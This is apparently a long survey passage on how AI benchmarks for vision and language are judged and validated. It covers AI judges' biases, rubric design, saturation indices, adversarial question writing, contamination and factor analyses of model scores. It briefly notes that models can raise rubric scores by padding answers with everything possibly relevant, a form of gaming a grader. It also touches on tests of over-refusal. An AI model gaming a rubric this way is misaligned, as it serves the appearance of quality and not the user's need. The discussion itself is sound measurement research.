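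Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two fixed markers. For panels of markers, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends related measures, and suggests a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when a score is used to decide whether to deploy a system. Of the 55 papers on testing AI agents that Caban examined, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban selected the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share for the whole field may differ.

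The judge in *VIALS* agreed with human experts on 99.9% of 4,685 answers. Chance explains little of this agreement. If about a fifth of the answers were right, two markers would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would still be above 0.99. But the task was easy, since the judge only had to decide whether a short answer meant the same as the reference.

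Harder judging leaves more room for bias. AI judges may favour longer answers, answers in their own style, or whichever of two answers they see first. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes several precautions:

- **Length.** On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the headline score falls by 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A reply of 4,000 characters loses about 12 points. This discourages padding, though it also penalises a long reply that needed to be long.
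- **Own style.** On a test of legal work, judges from three companies mark every criterion, and Artificial Analysis averages their verdicts. It found little sign that they favoured models from their own families.
- **Order.** When a judge compares two documents, the company hides the models' names and assigns the labels A and B at random. A judge that prefers the first document then makes the results noisier but doesn't consistently help one model.

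In the company's test of videos that models create by writing code, Gemini 4 Argon is the only judge and is also one of the models tested.

Judging errors matter most when they differ between models. If a model meets a share *t* of the criteria, and the judge wrongly fails a share *f* of those it meets and wrongly passes a share *g* of the rest, the reported score is

*t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*g*

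With *f* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.10, true scores of 57% and 54% become 58.5% and 55.9%. The gap shrinks slightly, but the order stays the same. If the judge wrongly passed 16% of the second model's failures but still only 10% of the first's, the second model would score higher, at 58.7%. On MKA, the judge is an OpenAI model and the three leaders are from Anthropic and Google, so a bias towards OpenAI models can't explain their lead, though it could affect where OpenAI's models rank.

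### Judging pictures and video

Much of the evidence on judging visual answers comes from tests in which the judge needs little or no visual input. In VCR-Bench and Humanity's Sixth Sense, the judge compared a model's words with a written reference. The judge in VIALS-AA also starts with text alone and receives the images only if it can't compare the answers without them. High agreement in these tests shows that models can compare pieces of text.

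A marked-up engineering drawing is harder to judge, because the judge has to see whether the red circle is around the right valve, which may mean following a pipe across a crowded page. In early 2026, BabyVision showed that leading models were poor at following tangled lines. A judge with this weakness would accept a wrong circle from a model that made the same mistake. MKA's launch announcement doesn't report how often GPT-6 Luna agrees with experts on such work. Until someone measures this, its scores for marked-up images deserve more caution than its scores for spreadsheets.

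The judge of the coded videos receives only eight frames per second, so it can miss a glitch shorter than an eighth of a second that a viewer might notice.

### What rubrics repair and what they miss

Rubrics make open-ended work much easier to mark by breaking it into specific questions that two people can check, such as whether a safety report identifies a blocked exit. A judge asked only whether the report is good may reward confident writing and a tidy layout. Experts can weight the questions so that finding the exit counts for more than formatting the title page, and developers can use the individual verdicts to see what went wrong.

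But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of. The fire-safety report above could meet every criterion and still describe a seventh exit that doesn't exist, because no criterion mentions one. A user might consider that the report's worst fault. A model may also lose marks for a sound solution that the experts didn't expect. And since most criteria reward including something, a model can raise its score by including everything that might be relevant, even if nobody would want to read the result.

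Artificial Analysis changed its legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, partly for this reason. The test has 120 private tasks, with a median of 55 criteria per task. Harvey, the legal AI company that created it, had found that invented facts were a main reason lawyers rejected one of two otherwise thorough documents. The new version therefore adds a separate check, in which one judge lists statements that contradict the case files or have no basis in them, and another tries to dismiss each accusation. If the second judge can't dismiss a serious accusation, the task scores zero, no matter how many criteria the document met.

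The headline score also gives no partial credit, so a document counts only if the judge passes it on every criterion. This comes much closer to measuring whether a lawyer could use the document as it stands, but the check compares the document only with the case files and doesn't look for errors in the law it cites.

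## Whether saturation and shortcuts explain the succession of tests

Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe the history of these tests as a cycle in which researchers build a test, models saturate it or find shortcuts, and researchers build a harder one. The table compares the nine cases, using one test from each.

| Test | Ability claimed | Kind of answer | Main flaw found | Repair | Time to saturation |
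|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (2015) | Answering questions about a picture | A word or short phrase | Answers guessable from the question | VQA v2, VQA-CP | About 5 years (v2) |
| VCR (2018) | Explaining a scene | Two multiple choices | Clues in the wording | Tests that grade written steps | Almost 6 years |
| Winoground (2022) | Linking word order to pictures | Scores for four pairings | Many items also need other skills | Sorting items by what they need | Not by 2025 |
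| MMMU (2023) | College-level expertise | Mostly multiple choice | Many questions answerable without the image | MMMU-Pro | About 2 years |
| VSI-Bench (2024) | Remembering a room's layout | Numbers and multiple choice | Predictable answers | VSI-Bench-Debiased | Not yet |
| Phantom-0 (2026) | Noticing a missing image | Written reply | Possible errors by the AI judge | None reported | Not yet |
| BabyVision (2026) | Basic visual skills | Short answer or multiple choice | Total depends on the mix of tasks | None reported | Not at launch |
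| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out new rules | A completed grid | Practice on similar puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, then games | 5 to 7 years |
| ALFRED (2019) | Following household instructions | Actions in a simulator | Models memorise familiar rooms | Ranking by success in new rooms | Not shown |

The times are only roughly comparable, because those for VQA v2 and VCR run until a model matched the human score, while those for MMMU and ARC-AGI-1 run until the leading scores were close to the top.

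Newer tests seem to saturate faster. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 reached 95.8% 20 months after its release, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% after six months, though only in one of its two harnesses. Tests of text show the same pattern. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, saturated within a year.

But these times depend heavily on when a test came out. Models that reason at length before answering appeared about five years after ARC-AGI-1 but before ARC-AGI-2, so the second test's faster saturation doesn't show that it was a worse test. Averaging the times would also make saturation look faster than it is, because the average would leave out every test that hasn't saturated yet.

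### Where the cycle fits

The cycle describes revisions of the same test well. VQA v2, VQA-CP, SugarCrepe and MMMU-Pro were responses to shortcuts. Video-MME-v2 was a response to saturation. So was the harder version of VQA that *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced when scores on VQA v2 were approaching the human level.

Saturation and shortcuts are a less convincing explanation for the moves from one kind of test to another. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj argue that researchers turned from naming objects to answering questions partly because image classifiers relied on texture and other shortcuts. But VQA appeared in 2015, three years before the main study of classifiers' reliance on texture and five years before the study of their reliance on backgrounds. The error rate of ImageNet's winning entries was also still falling at the time.

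Researchers created VCR, MMMU and VSI-Bench mainly to measure something that existing tests left out. VCR came out when models were still well below people on VQA v2. Concern about shortcuts influenced how its wrong answers were chosen, but its main aim was to test whether models could justify their answers. MMMU added specialist knowledge while models were still failing Winoground, and VSI-Bench later added memory for places. Models had also become able to handle longer and more varied inputs, such as video.

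### How to measure saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 benchmarks. They excluded multimodal tests, so their results are only indirect evidence about the tests in this report.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls a benchmark saturated if its leading models score too close together to tell apart and are also near the highest score the test allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model may separate the scores again. In slides of the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of a stagnated benchmark whose scores separated again in this way.

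Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

index = e^(−*R*²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and *n* is the number of items. An index near 1 means the models are tightly clustered, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The usual formula for uncertainty divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that very large benchmarks don't appear unsaturated merely because of their size.

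That choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 86% and the fifth-best 82%:

| Number of items | Index using √*n* | Index using *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 900 | 0.84 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | Almost 0 |

With 900 items, the first version of the index calls the test highly saturated, while the second finds a clear difference between the models.

Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into five bands, from very low to very high. Only 18% stayed in the same band when they used *n* instead of √*n*, but the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

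The index also doesn't measure the second condition in the definition, because it uses the best score so far as the highest possible score. If five models all scored between 30% and 31% on a 900-item test, the index would be about 0.99, though the test would be far from solved. Scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated before the tests were close to solved.

### What slows saturation

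Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features associated with saturation, and age was one of the two most consistent. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance.

The other was size. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula for the index. In the table above, the index falls from 0.94 to 0.55 as the number of items grows, although the scores stay the same. More items help to separate models, but the study can't show that they also delay the point at which models master the task.

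Keeping items private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices, and this comparison is stronger because the groups were similar in size (31 and 28) and age. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

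Expert authorship looked more promising, but it seems at best to delay saturation. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of similar age, and the study gives ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples that had lasted. However, ARC-AGI's first two versions were nearly saturated by November 2026, and Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj already regard BIG-Bench Hard as obsolete, citing a score of 90% for GPT-4o. Both accounts of BIG-Bench Hard may be right, since a test can still separate models at 90%.

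### High scores and shortcuts are separate problems

A test can saturate because models have learned to do what it measures. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra finished games that the public had never seen and usually needed fewer moves than people did. Nobody has reported a shortcut that would explain this, so it is reasonable to conclude that the model can play such games, at least when it receives them as text and keeps its reasoning between moves.

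The best scores on MMMU-Pro have also levelled off, at about 81%, but in the Mirage study's four-option version, models answered 45–50% of the questions without the images. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a test with known flaws the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that models have mastered the ability it tests.

Low scores don't rule out shortcuts either. The best models are still well below people on VSI-Bench, yet a text-only model scored 43% after training on part of the test. The top scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense are similarly low, but its answers seem harder to guess, since GPT-6 Astra passed only 7% of the questions without the picture or video.

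An overall score can't show how much of a gain reflects better models and how much reflects contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes this point about MMLU, a text test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Newer models generally scored higher on MMLU-Pro than older models had on MMLU. The paper proposes that researchers publish each question with every model's answer, and its own collection, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million such answers.

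A blind test, in which the model answers without the image, can separate some of the explanations. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a visual test and its predecessor scored 60%. If both score 30% without the image, the improvement probably comes from better use of the image. If the blind score rose from 30% to 50%, better guessing or contamination could explain the entire improvement.

### A ladder built for people

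Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj's four levels are meant to follow both history and difficulty, but the dates don't fit well. Level IV, the most advanced, includes three tests that came out years before MMMU, which belongs to Level III:

- **VirtualHome (2018)** asks a system to turn a description or video of a household activity into a sequence of simple actions. It scores how closely the sequence matches a reference and whether a simulator can carry it out.
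- **Social-IQ (2019)** asks multiple-choice questions about videos of people, such as what the atmosphere in a room is like.
- **ALFRED (2019)** gives instructions to a simulated household robot.

The Alternative Uses Test, also at Level IV, dates from the 1960s. Winoground belongs to Level II, which supposedly ended around 2020, but it came out in 2022.

The evidence also conflicts with the order of difficulty. If each level were harder than the one below it, a model that did well on one level should also do well on the lower ones, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% on MMMU-Pro and only 50% on BabyVision. Most adults would find BabyVision easy and fail MMMU questions outside their own subject.

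The levels are a convenient way to group tests by subject, but they don't measure how far a model has progressed. They resemble a human education, which starts with naming things and goes on to college examinations. People usually learn to see and move long before they study engineering, but models learn from text and images in no such order.

### What the star ratings compare

The survey also rates each level on six dimensions, with up to five stars for each. "Hygiene" means protection against contamination and overfitting to the test. The table shows the verbal labels that go with the stars.

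| Dimension | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Foundational | Moderate | Expert-level | Apex capability |
| Reliability | Gold standard | Mixed | Low | Low |
| Robustness | Critical failure | High | Moderate | Brittle |
| Hygiene | High | Low | Critical crisis | High |
| Cost | Optimal | Moderate | Very high | Prohibitive |
| Fairness | Critical failure | Improving | High priority | Complex |

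The skill ratings repeat the human order of difficulty, so they can't serve as evidence for it. The robustness ratings are inconsistent because some describe the models and others describe the tests. Level I gets a low rating because models relied on texture, but Level II gets a high one because its tests were designed to expose such weaknesses. Models did badly on those tests, so rating the models would have given Level II a low rating too.

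The hygiene rating also changes meaning between levels. At Level II, it is low mainly because answers are easy to guess. The survey puts accuracy without the image at about 60% on the first VQA dataset, but the original study's question-only model scored 50%. At Level III, the rating concerns test questions leaking into training data. For fairness, "high priority" describes what researchers care about and is little evidence of how fair the tests are.

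A single rating for each level also hides large differences between tests. Level IV gets its high hygiene rating because simulators can generate new environments, but Social-IQ uses fixed videos, and answers to the Alternative Uses Test are easy to find online. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj acknowledge that the hygiene ratings are partly subjective and offer them as a rough guide. It would be more useful to rate each test separately and distinguish its weaknesses from those of the models.

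The trend toward more expensive tests is more convincing, since long simulations and human judges cost more than checking a label. But a multiple-choice test such as Social-IQ is cheap to mark.

### Questions written to fool a model

As a remedy, the survey proposes "living" benchmarks, which keep changing so that models can't be tuned to a fixed set of questions. Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a website for making such tests. People write questions that a current model gets wrong, and others check that the questions are fair. Developers can train better models on these questions, and in the next round people write questions that the new models get wrong.

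Dynabench began with text, but Sheng and colleagues used it to build AdVQA, a set of 28,522 questions about photographs. Workers wrote questions to try to fool MoViE+MCAN, the model that won the 2020 VQA challenge. Two or three other workers checked each question, and ten more supplied answers. The table shows scores in per cent.

| Who answered | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 91.2 |
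| MoViE+MCAN, the targeted model | 73.6 | 10.3 |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 71.4 | 26.6 |
| UNITER (large) | 73.6 | 26.9 |
| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.7 | 33.5 |
| BERT, question only | 39.5 | 26.9 |

AdVQA shows that strong VQA models still failed many questions that people found easy. But the size of the targeted model's drop in score is misleading, because another model with the same design scored 16 points higher. Some of the questions probably exploited quirks of the one trained model. Sheng and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the gap, that they tuned the other models using AdVQA's validation questions.

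The new questions also separated models poorly. UNITER led the question-only model by 34 points on VQA v2 but had no lead on AdVQA. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, AdVQA was close to stagnation from the start.

Each question took almost four minutes to write on average, or about 1,800 hours in total, not counting the time spent checking and answering them. Writing such questions takes longer when models are better. In later rounds of ANLI, a text test built in the same way, workers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts. According to *Dynatask* (2022), the AdVQA leaderboard later added a second adversarial dataset, from Microsoft and Tsinghua University.

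Scores from different rounds aren't comparable, because each round targets different models. A model that scores 40% in round three may be better than one that scored 60% in round one.

### Other ways to keep a test fresh

Dated questions ask about events after a model's training ended. RealTimeQA publishes new questions about the news every week, and LiveBench replaces questions about twice a year. A model can't have memorised the answers, but it can still guess them, or find them online if it can search. Someone has to keep writing and checking questions, and a quiet news week may produce an easier test. Using a model to write them is cheaper but raises doubts about their quality.

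Private test sets keep the questions the same, so they are the best option for comparing models over time. They stop developers from downloading the test, but a company that runs its own model on the questions could still record them. Keeping questions private also doesn't remove patterns they share with public ones. In the Mirage study, a text-only model trained on public chest X-ray questions beat multimodal models on the private ones. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the questions for errors, and it conflicts with the proposal to publish every question and answer.

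**Generated environments** can give a robot a different home on every run. In the Habitat Challenge, teams submit their programs and organisers run them in homes the teams haven't seen. Memorising a particular room is therefore useless, but a model can still learn how the generator usually arranges things, as models can learn the patterns in VSI-Bench's templates. Simulators are also expensive to run, and success in one may not carry over to a real home.

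If each model gets different environments, some of the difference between their scores will be due to luck. With 100 tasks each and success rates of about 60%, the difference has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Giving every model the same new environments avoids this extra noise, but those environments then become a fixed test until the next update.

### Comparing scores when the questions change

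The simplest way to compare two versions of a test is to run an old model on the new version. Suppose model A scored 70% on last year's version and model B scores 65% on this year's. If A scores 55% on this year's version, B is ten points ahead on the same questions. Without A's second score, the drop from 70% to 65% could mean either that B is a weaker model or that the questions are harder.

This is impossible if A's developer has withdrawn A. Test makers could instead repeat some questions in every version, but those would gradually become as familiar as the questions in an old fixed test.

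Another approach links tests through models that have been evaluated on more than one of them. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. The method can compare models that share no benchmark, but it assumes that all 38 measure one general ability.

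## What the scores say about broad abilities

People make an assumption like Ho and colleagues' when they take a good result on a visual test as evidence that a model understands images or is approaching human intelligence. Psychologists have spent decades working out what evidence such claims need, and AI researchers have begun to apply their methods to benchmarks.

### From one score to a general ability

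Cambrian-S-7B, which its makers trained on spatial questions, scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench. Someone could cite this score to support any of these claims, but each claim needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model earned 67.5% of the marks | A correct answer key and scoring program |
| It would do about as well on new questions of the same kind | Items that are a fair sample of that kind |
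| It can remember the layout of a room | Evidence that it used the video, and similar results on other tests of this ability |
| It has good visual understanding in general | Tests of many other visual abilities |
| It could guide a household robot | Trials in homes with the same model and harness |

The third claim is already doubtful, because similar training helped another model almost as much without the video, and Cambrian-S failed VSI-SUPER's recall questions on long videos.

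The third claim also depends on how the ability is defined. Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2026) that treating a score as evidence of an ability assumes a theory of that ability, which benchmark makers rarely state. Suppose a model can read charts but can't subtract. If every question on a chart test needs both skills, the model will score close to zero, and a reader might conclude that it can't read charts. If either skill is enough to answer each question, the model will score close to 100%.

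*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what a valid test requires. On the causal account, the ability must exist in the model and cause the model's score. On the inferential account, the evidence must support the particular conclusion people draw from the score. The nomological account defines an ability by its expected relations to tasks and other abilities, and the scores should show those relations.

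Freiesleben prefers the third account for language models. The first would require finding reasoning inside the model, and researchers have so far mostly identified mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. The second leaves the meaning of "reasoning" largely undefined. Under the third, researchers might predict that reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores but are unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. If the prediction fails, either the tests or the theory could be at fault, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone.

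An argument can fail even if each step has good support. In an example from *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), a benchmark gives a model legal texts and asks questions about them, while a law firm separately checks memos drafted by a product based on the model and reviewed by lawyers. Both studies may be sound, but neither shows that the benchmark score predicts the quality of the memos. Two studies can be linked in one argument only if they match in the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or if someone tests the differences.

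### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to the fourth kind of claim in the table. It compares general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book, which is supposed to show everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

Neither ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, nor GLUE, a set of language tasks, followed a theory of what seeing or understanding language involves, yet people treated progress on them as progress towards general abilities. In 2021, Microsoft called a model's result on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI". GLUE's makers chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and rejected some because of licences or awkward formats. ImageNet took its categories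 from WordNet, which linguists had built for another purpose. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% from China.

Raji and colleagues don't think a larger dataset would help a benchmark measure broad abilities. They accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks, but for broader questions they recommend other methods, such as studying a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

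Every examination is finite, but a driving examiner who watches someone on a few roads still learns something about how that person will drive on others. This kind of inference works when the test items are a fair sample of a defined set, such as all the questions that VSI-Bench's templates could produce. It is much less convincing for "everything visual", because nobody can list that set or draw a sample from it.

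Scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests across 591 language models, so a model's score on one test helps predict its scores on tests it hasn't taken. Reynolds accepts this but points out that several explanations fit the same results. A model that does well in law, mathematics and coding may have a general ability, or it may be good at short tasks in familiar formats. An unfamiliar kind of task might help separate these explanations, but an economics test in the same format wouldn't. Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower on BabyVision than on MMMU-Pro, which suggests that the narrower explanation is sometimes right.

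Reynolds also accepts that limited findings can add up. If a benchmark predicts how well models read real engineering drawings, and that predicts how many errors remain after an engineer's check, its scores may be evidence about the final work. The conclusion covers only the links that researchers have tested.

### What benchmark makers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences. It included tests with images but left out those that needed audio or video. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper described its test.

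| What the paper provides | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the test measures | 78.2 |
| Evidence that the test measures it | 53.4 |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2 |
| A human baseline | 32.4 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, meaning that other researchers use the same word differently or that the term has no clear definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Using such data can make a test unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics examination that students sit without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't show how well the model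 would handle harder arithmetic.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only 0.52 after correcting for chance. The review also counts what papers report, and a test can be valid even if its makers never explain why.

### Whether tests of the same ability agree

Psychologists check a new test by comparing its scores with those from other tests. The scores should correlate strongly with tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank or space the models the same way, and 0 means that their results are unrelated.

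In a hypothetical set of four tests, two measure spatial reasoning and two measure subject knowledge. For each ability, one test is multiple-choice and the other has written answers that an AI judge marks. The table shows three patterns that the correlations between test scores could follow.

| Pair of tests | Abilities separate | Format dominates | Everything agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
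| Different ability, same format | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Different ability and format | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The first column shows the result a test maker would hope for. In the second, a model's score depends more on the format of the questions than on their content. In the third, the tests agree well, but there is little reason to give them different names.

A common summary is the average correlation between abilities divided by the average correlation within them. This ratio is 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31 in the first column, 0.55 / 0.40 = 1.38 in the second and 0.825 / 0.85 = 0.97 in the third. Researchers usually take a ratio above 0.90 as a sign that two supposedly separate abilities overlap too much.

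In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable. One of these required single-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route such as "west north". Most of the models scored zero on all 52.

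The capability tests looked most like the third column. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with one another. Desai and colleagues checked this by predicting individual answers, first with one ability score per model and then with separate scores for the two tests in a pair. They measured accuracy by how often a right answer received a higher prediction than a wrong one. Separate scores improved accuracy by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning tests.

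The method can detect a difference when there is one. The improvement was 0.062 when tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were paired with tests of whether it answers harmless ones. A model that refuses everything does well on the first kind and badly on the second.

Format also mattered, as in the second column. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted a higher correlation between two tests' scores more strongly than a shared ability did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The effects of format and ability are hard to separate, though, because AI judges seem to have marked mainly the refusal tests.

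Some tests may not measure what they are meant to. BBQ is meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests.

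The benchmarks Desai and colleagues list are text tests, so their study can't show whether visual abilities separate any better. They also caution that safety tests may show low agreement because the concepts they measure cover several different things, not necessarily because the tests are bad.

### Finding one factor in many scores

When all the tests correlate, researchers often look for a single factor behind them. The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In the made-up table, this is the plain sum of the four scores after putting them on a common scale. Its share of the variation is the average correlation of one test with all four, counting its correlation of 1 with itself:

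- Abilities separate: (1 + 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 4 = 58%
- Format dominates: (1 + 0.40 + 0.80 + 0.30) / 4 = 63%
- Everything agrees: (1 + 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 4 = 88%

The first component explains more than half of the variation even when the tests measure two clearly different abilities. The columns differ in the second component, which in the first column contrasts spatial reasoning with knowledge and explains another 33%. In the second column it contrasts the two formats and explains 28%, and in the third it explains only 5%. Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each test and then explains the variation they share.

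Zhu applied both methods to a leaderboard from July 2026. On 12 benchmarks, the first component explained 79.4% of the variation among 96 models and settings. A comparison with random data supported keeping only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

But a simple index loses some information. Zhu withheld each of four tests of paid professional work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The average of those benchmarks' scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better with the linear methods that predicted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

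The number of factors also depends on the data and the rule for counting them. One earlier study found three factors in 27 tasks, and another found eight in 44 benchmarks. The structure may change over time too. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which the first component's share fell from 92% in 2023–2024 to 64% after models that reason at length appeared.

Zhu's result provides almost no evidence about vision. The leaderboard had one multimodal test, MMMU-Pro, and Zhu left it out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it.

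### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that uses Ho and colleagues' method. It extends the psychometric formula described earlier, with a capability *C* for each model and, for each benchmark, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* that determines how quickly scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A program chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose a chart test has a difficulty of 0, a film test has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the chart test, which gives it a capability of 1. Model B scores 50% on the film test, which gives it a capability of 2. B ranks higher even though its score is lower and the two models took no test in common. The comparison depends on other models that took both tests, since their results show how much harder the film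 test is.

The units are arbitrary, so an index of 150 doesn't mean 150% of anything. The index also can't show that a model is unusually good at films and bad at charts. Such a model gets a score somewhere in between, and the difference counts as error. The index is therefore useful for following overall progress, but a poor guide for choosing a model to read charts.

### General ability, size or shared training

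A large first factor can arise without a single general ability. If a school gave all its pupils tests of reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the older children would do better on all three. The scores would correlate strongly across the school, but much less among children of the same age.

Model size could have the same effect on scores as age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in language-model scores is largely a proxy for size. Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size from each test. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and did not produce the dominant factor.

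Developers rarely publish the size of leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the range of uncertainty included no decrease.

Shared training could have a similar effect. Developers collect much of the same web text, learn one another's methods and train their models on similar problems, so a new release may improve on many tests at once for many separate reasons. Leaderboards also contain near-copies, such as the rows among Zhu's 421 that show the same model under different reasoning settings, whereas a psychologist's sample would normally include each person once.

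None of this rules out a general ability. Larger models might do better on everything because their size gives them one. Correlations can't settle the question, but experiments that change one ability could help. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a model on puzzles like those in BabyVision, which raised its total score but not its score on following lines. This is limited evidence against a single visual ability, since it comes from one model and one kind of training.

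If newer models are better at nearly everything, an index will predict a new model's results fairly well, whatever the cause. The cause matters when someone wants to know whether a model can do something the tests left out.

### Ten abilities and a total

Another approach starts with a list of abilities and tests each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It divides these abilities into ten areas worth 10% each, including visual and auditory processing. The paper scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

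The list draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Freiesleben describes three levels in the theory, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. The theory is based on a large body of results from people. Whether machines have the same structure is a separate question, discussed in the section on tests that people find easy.

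Reynolds raises two problems with adding up such scores. Five points in mathematics may not represent the same amount of improvement as five points in hearing. And a total lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, a model that could neither see nor hear could still score 80%.

Other averages can penalise weak areas. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and the harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The table shows both means for two made-up models that each total 57%.

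| Area | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 57 |
| Reading and writing | 95 | 57 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 57 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 70 | 57 |
| Working memory | 50 | 57 |
| Storing long-term memories | 5 | 57 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 57 |
| Visual processing | 40 | 57 |
| Auditory processing | 50 | 57 |
| Speed | 40 | 57 |
| **Ordinary mean** | **57** | **57** |
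| **Geometric mean** | **46** | **57** |
| **Harmonic mean** | **28** | **57** |

Ten more points in general knowledge would raise the uneven model's ordinary mean to 58 and its geometric mean to 47. Ten more points in storing memories would also raise the ordinary mean to 58, but would raise the geometric mean to 51. If the score for storing memories were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too.

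This is reasonable if the weak area is a bottleneck, as memory would be for an assistant that has to learn a job over several months. It makes less sense for someone who wants a single document translated. The stricter means also depend heavily on the lowest score, which may come from one poorly designed test. In this example, an error of a few points in the memory score would change the total more than a much larger error in mathematics. Which weaknesses matter depends on the use, so the ten separate scores are more informative than any total.

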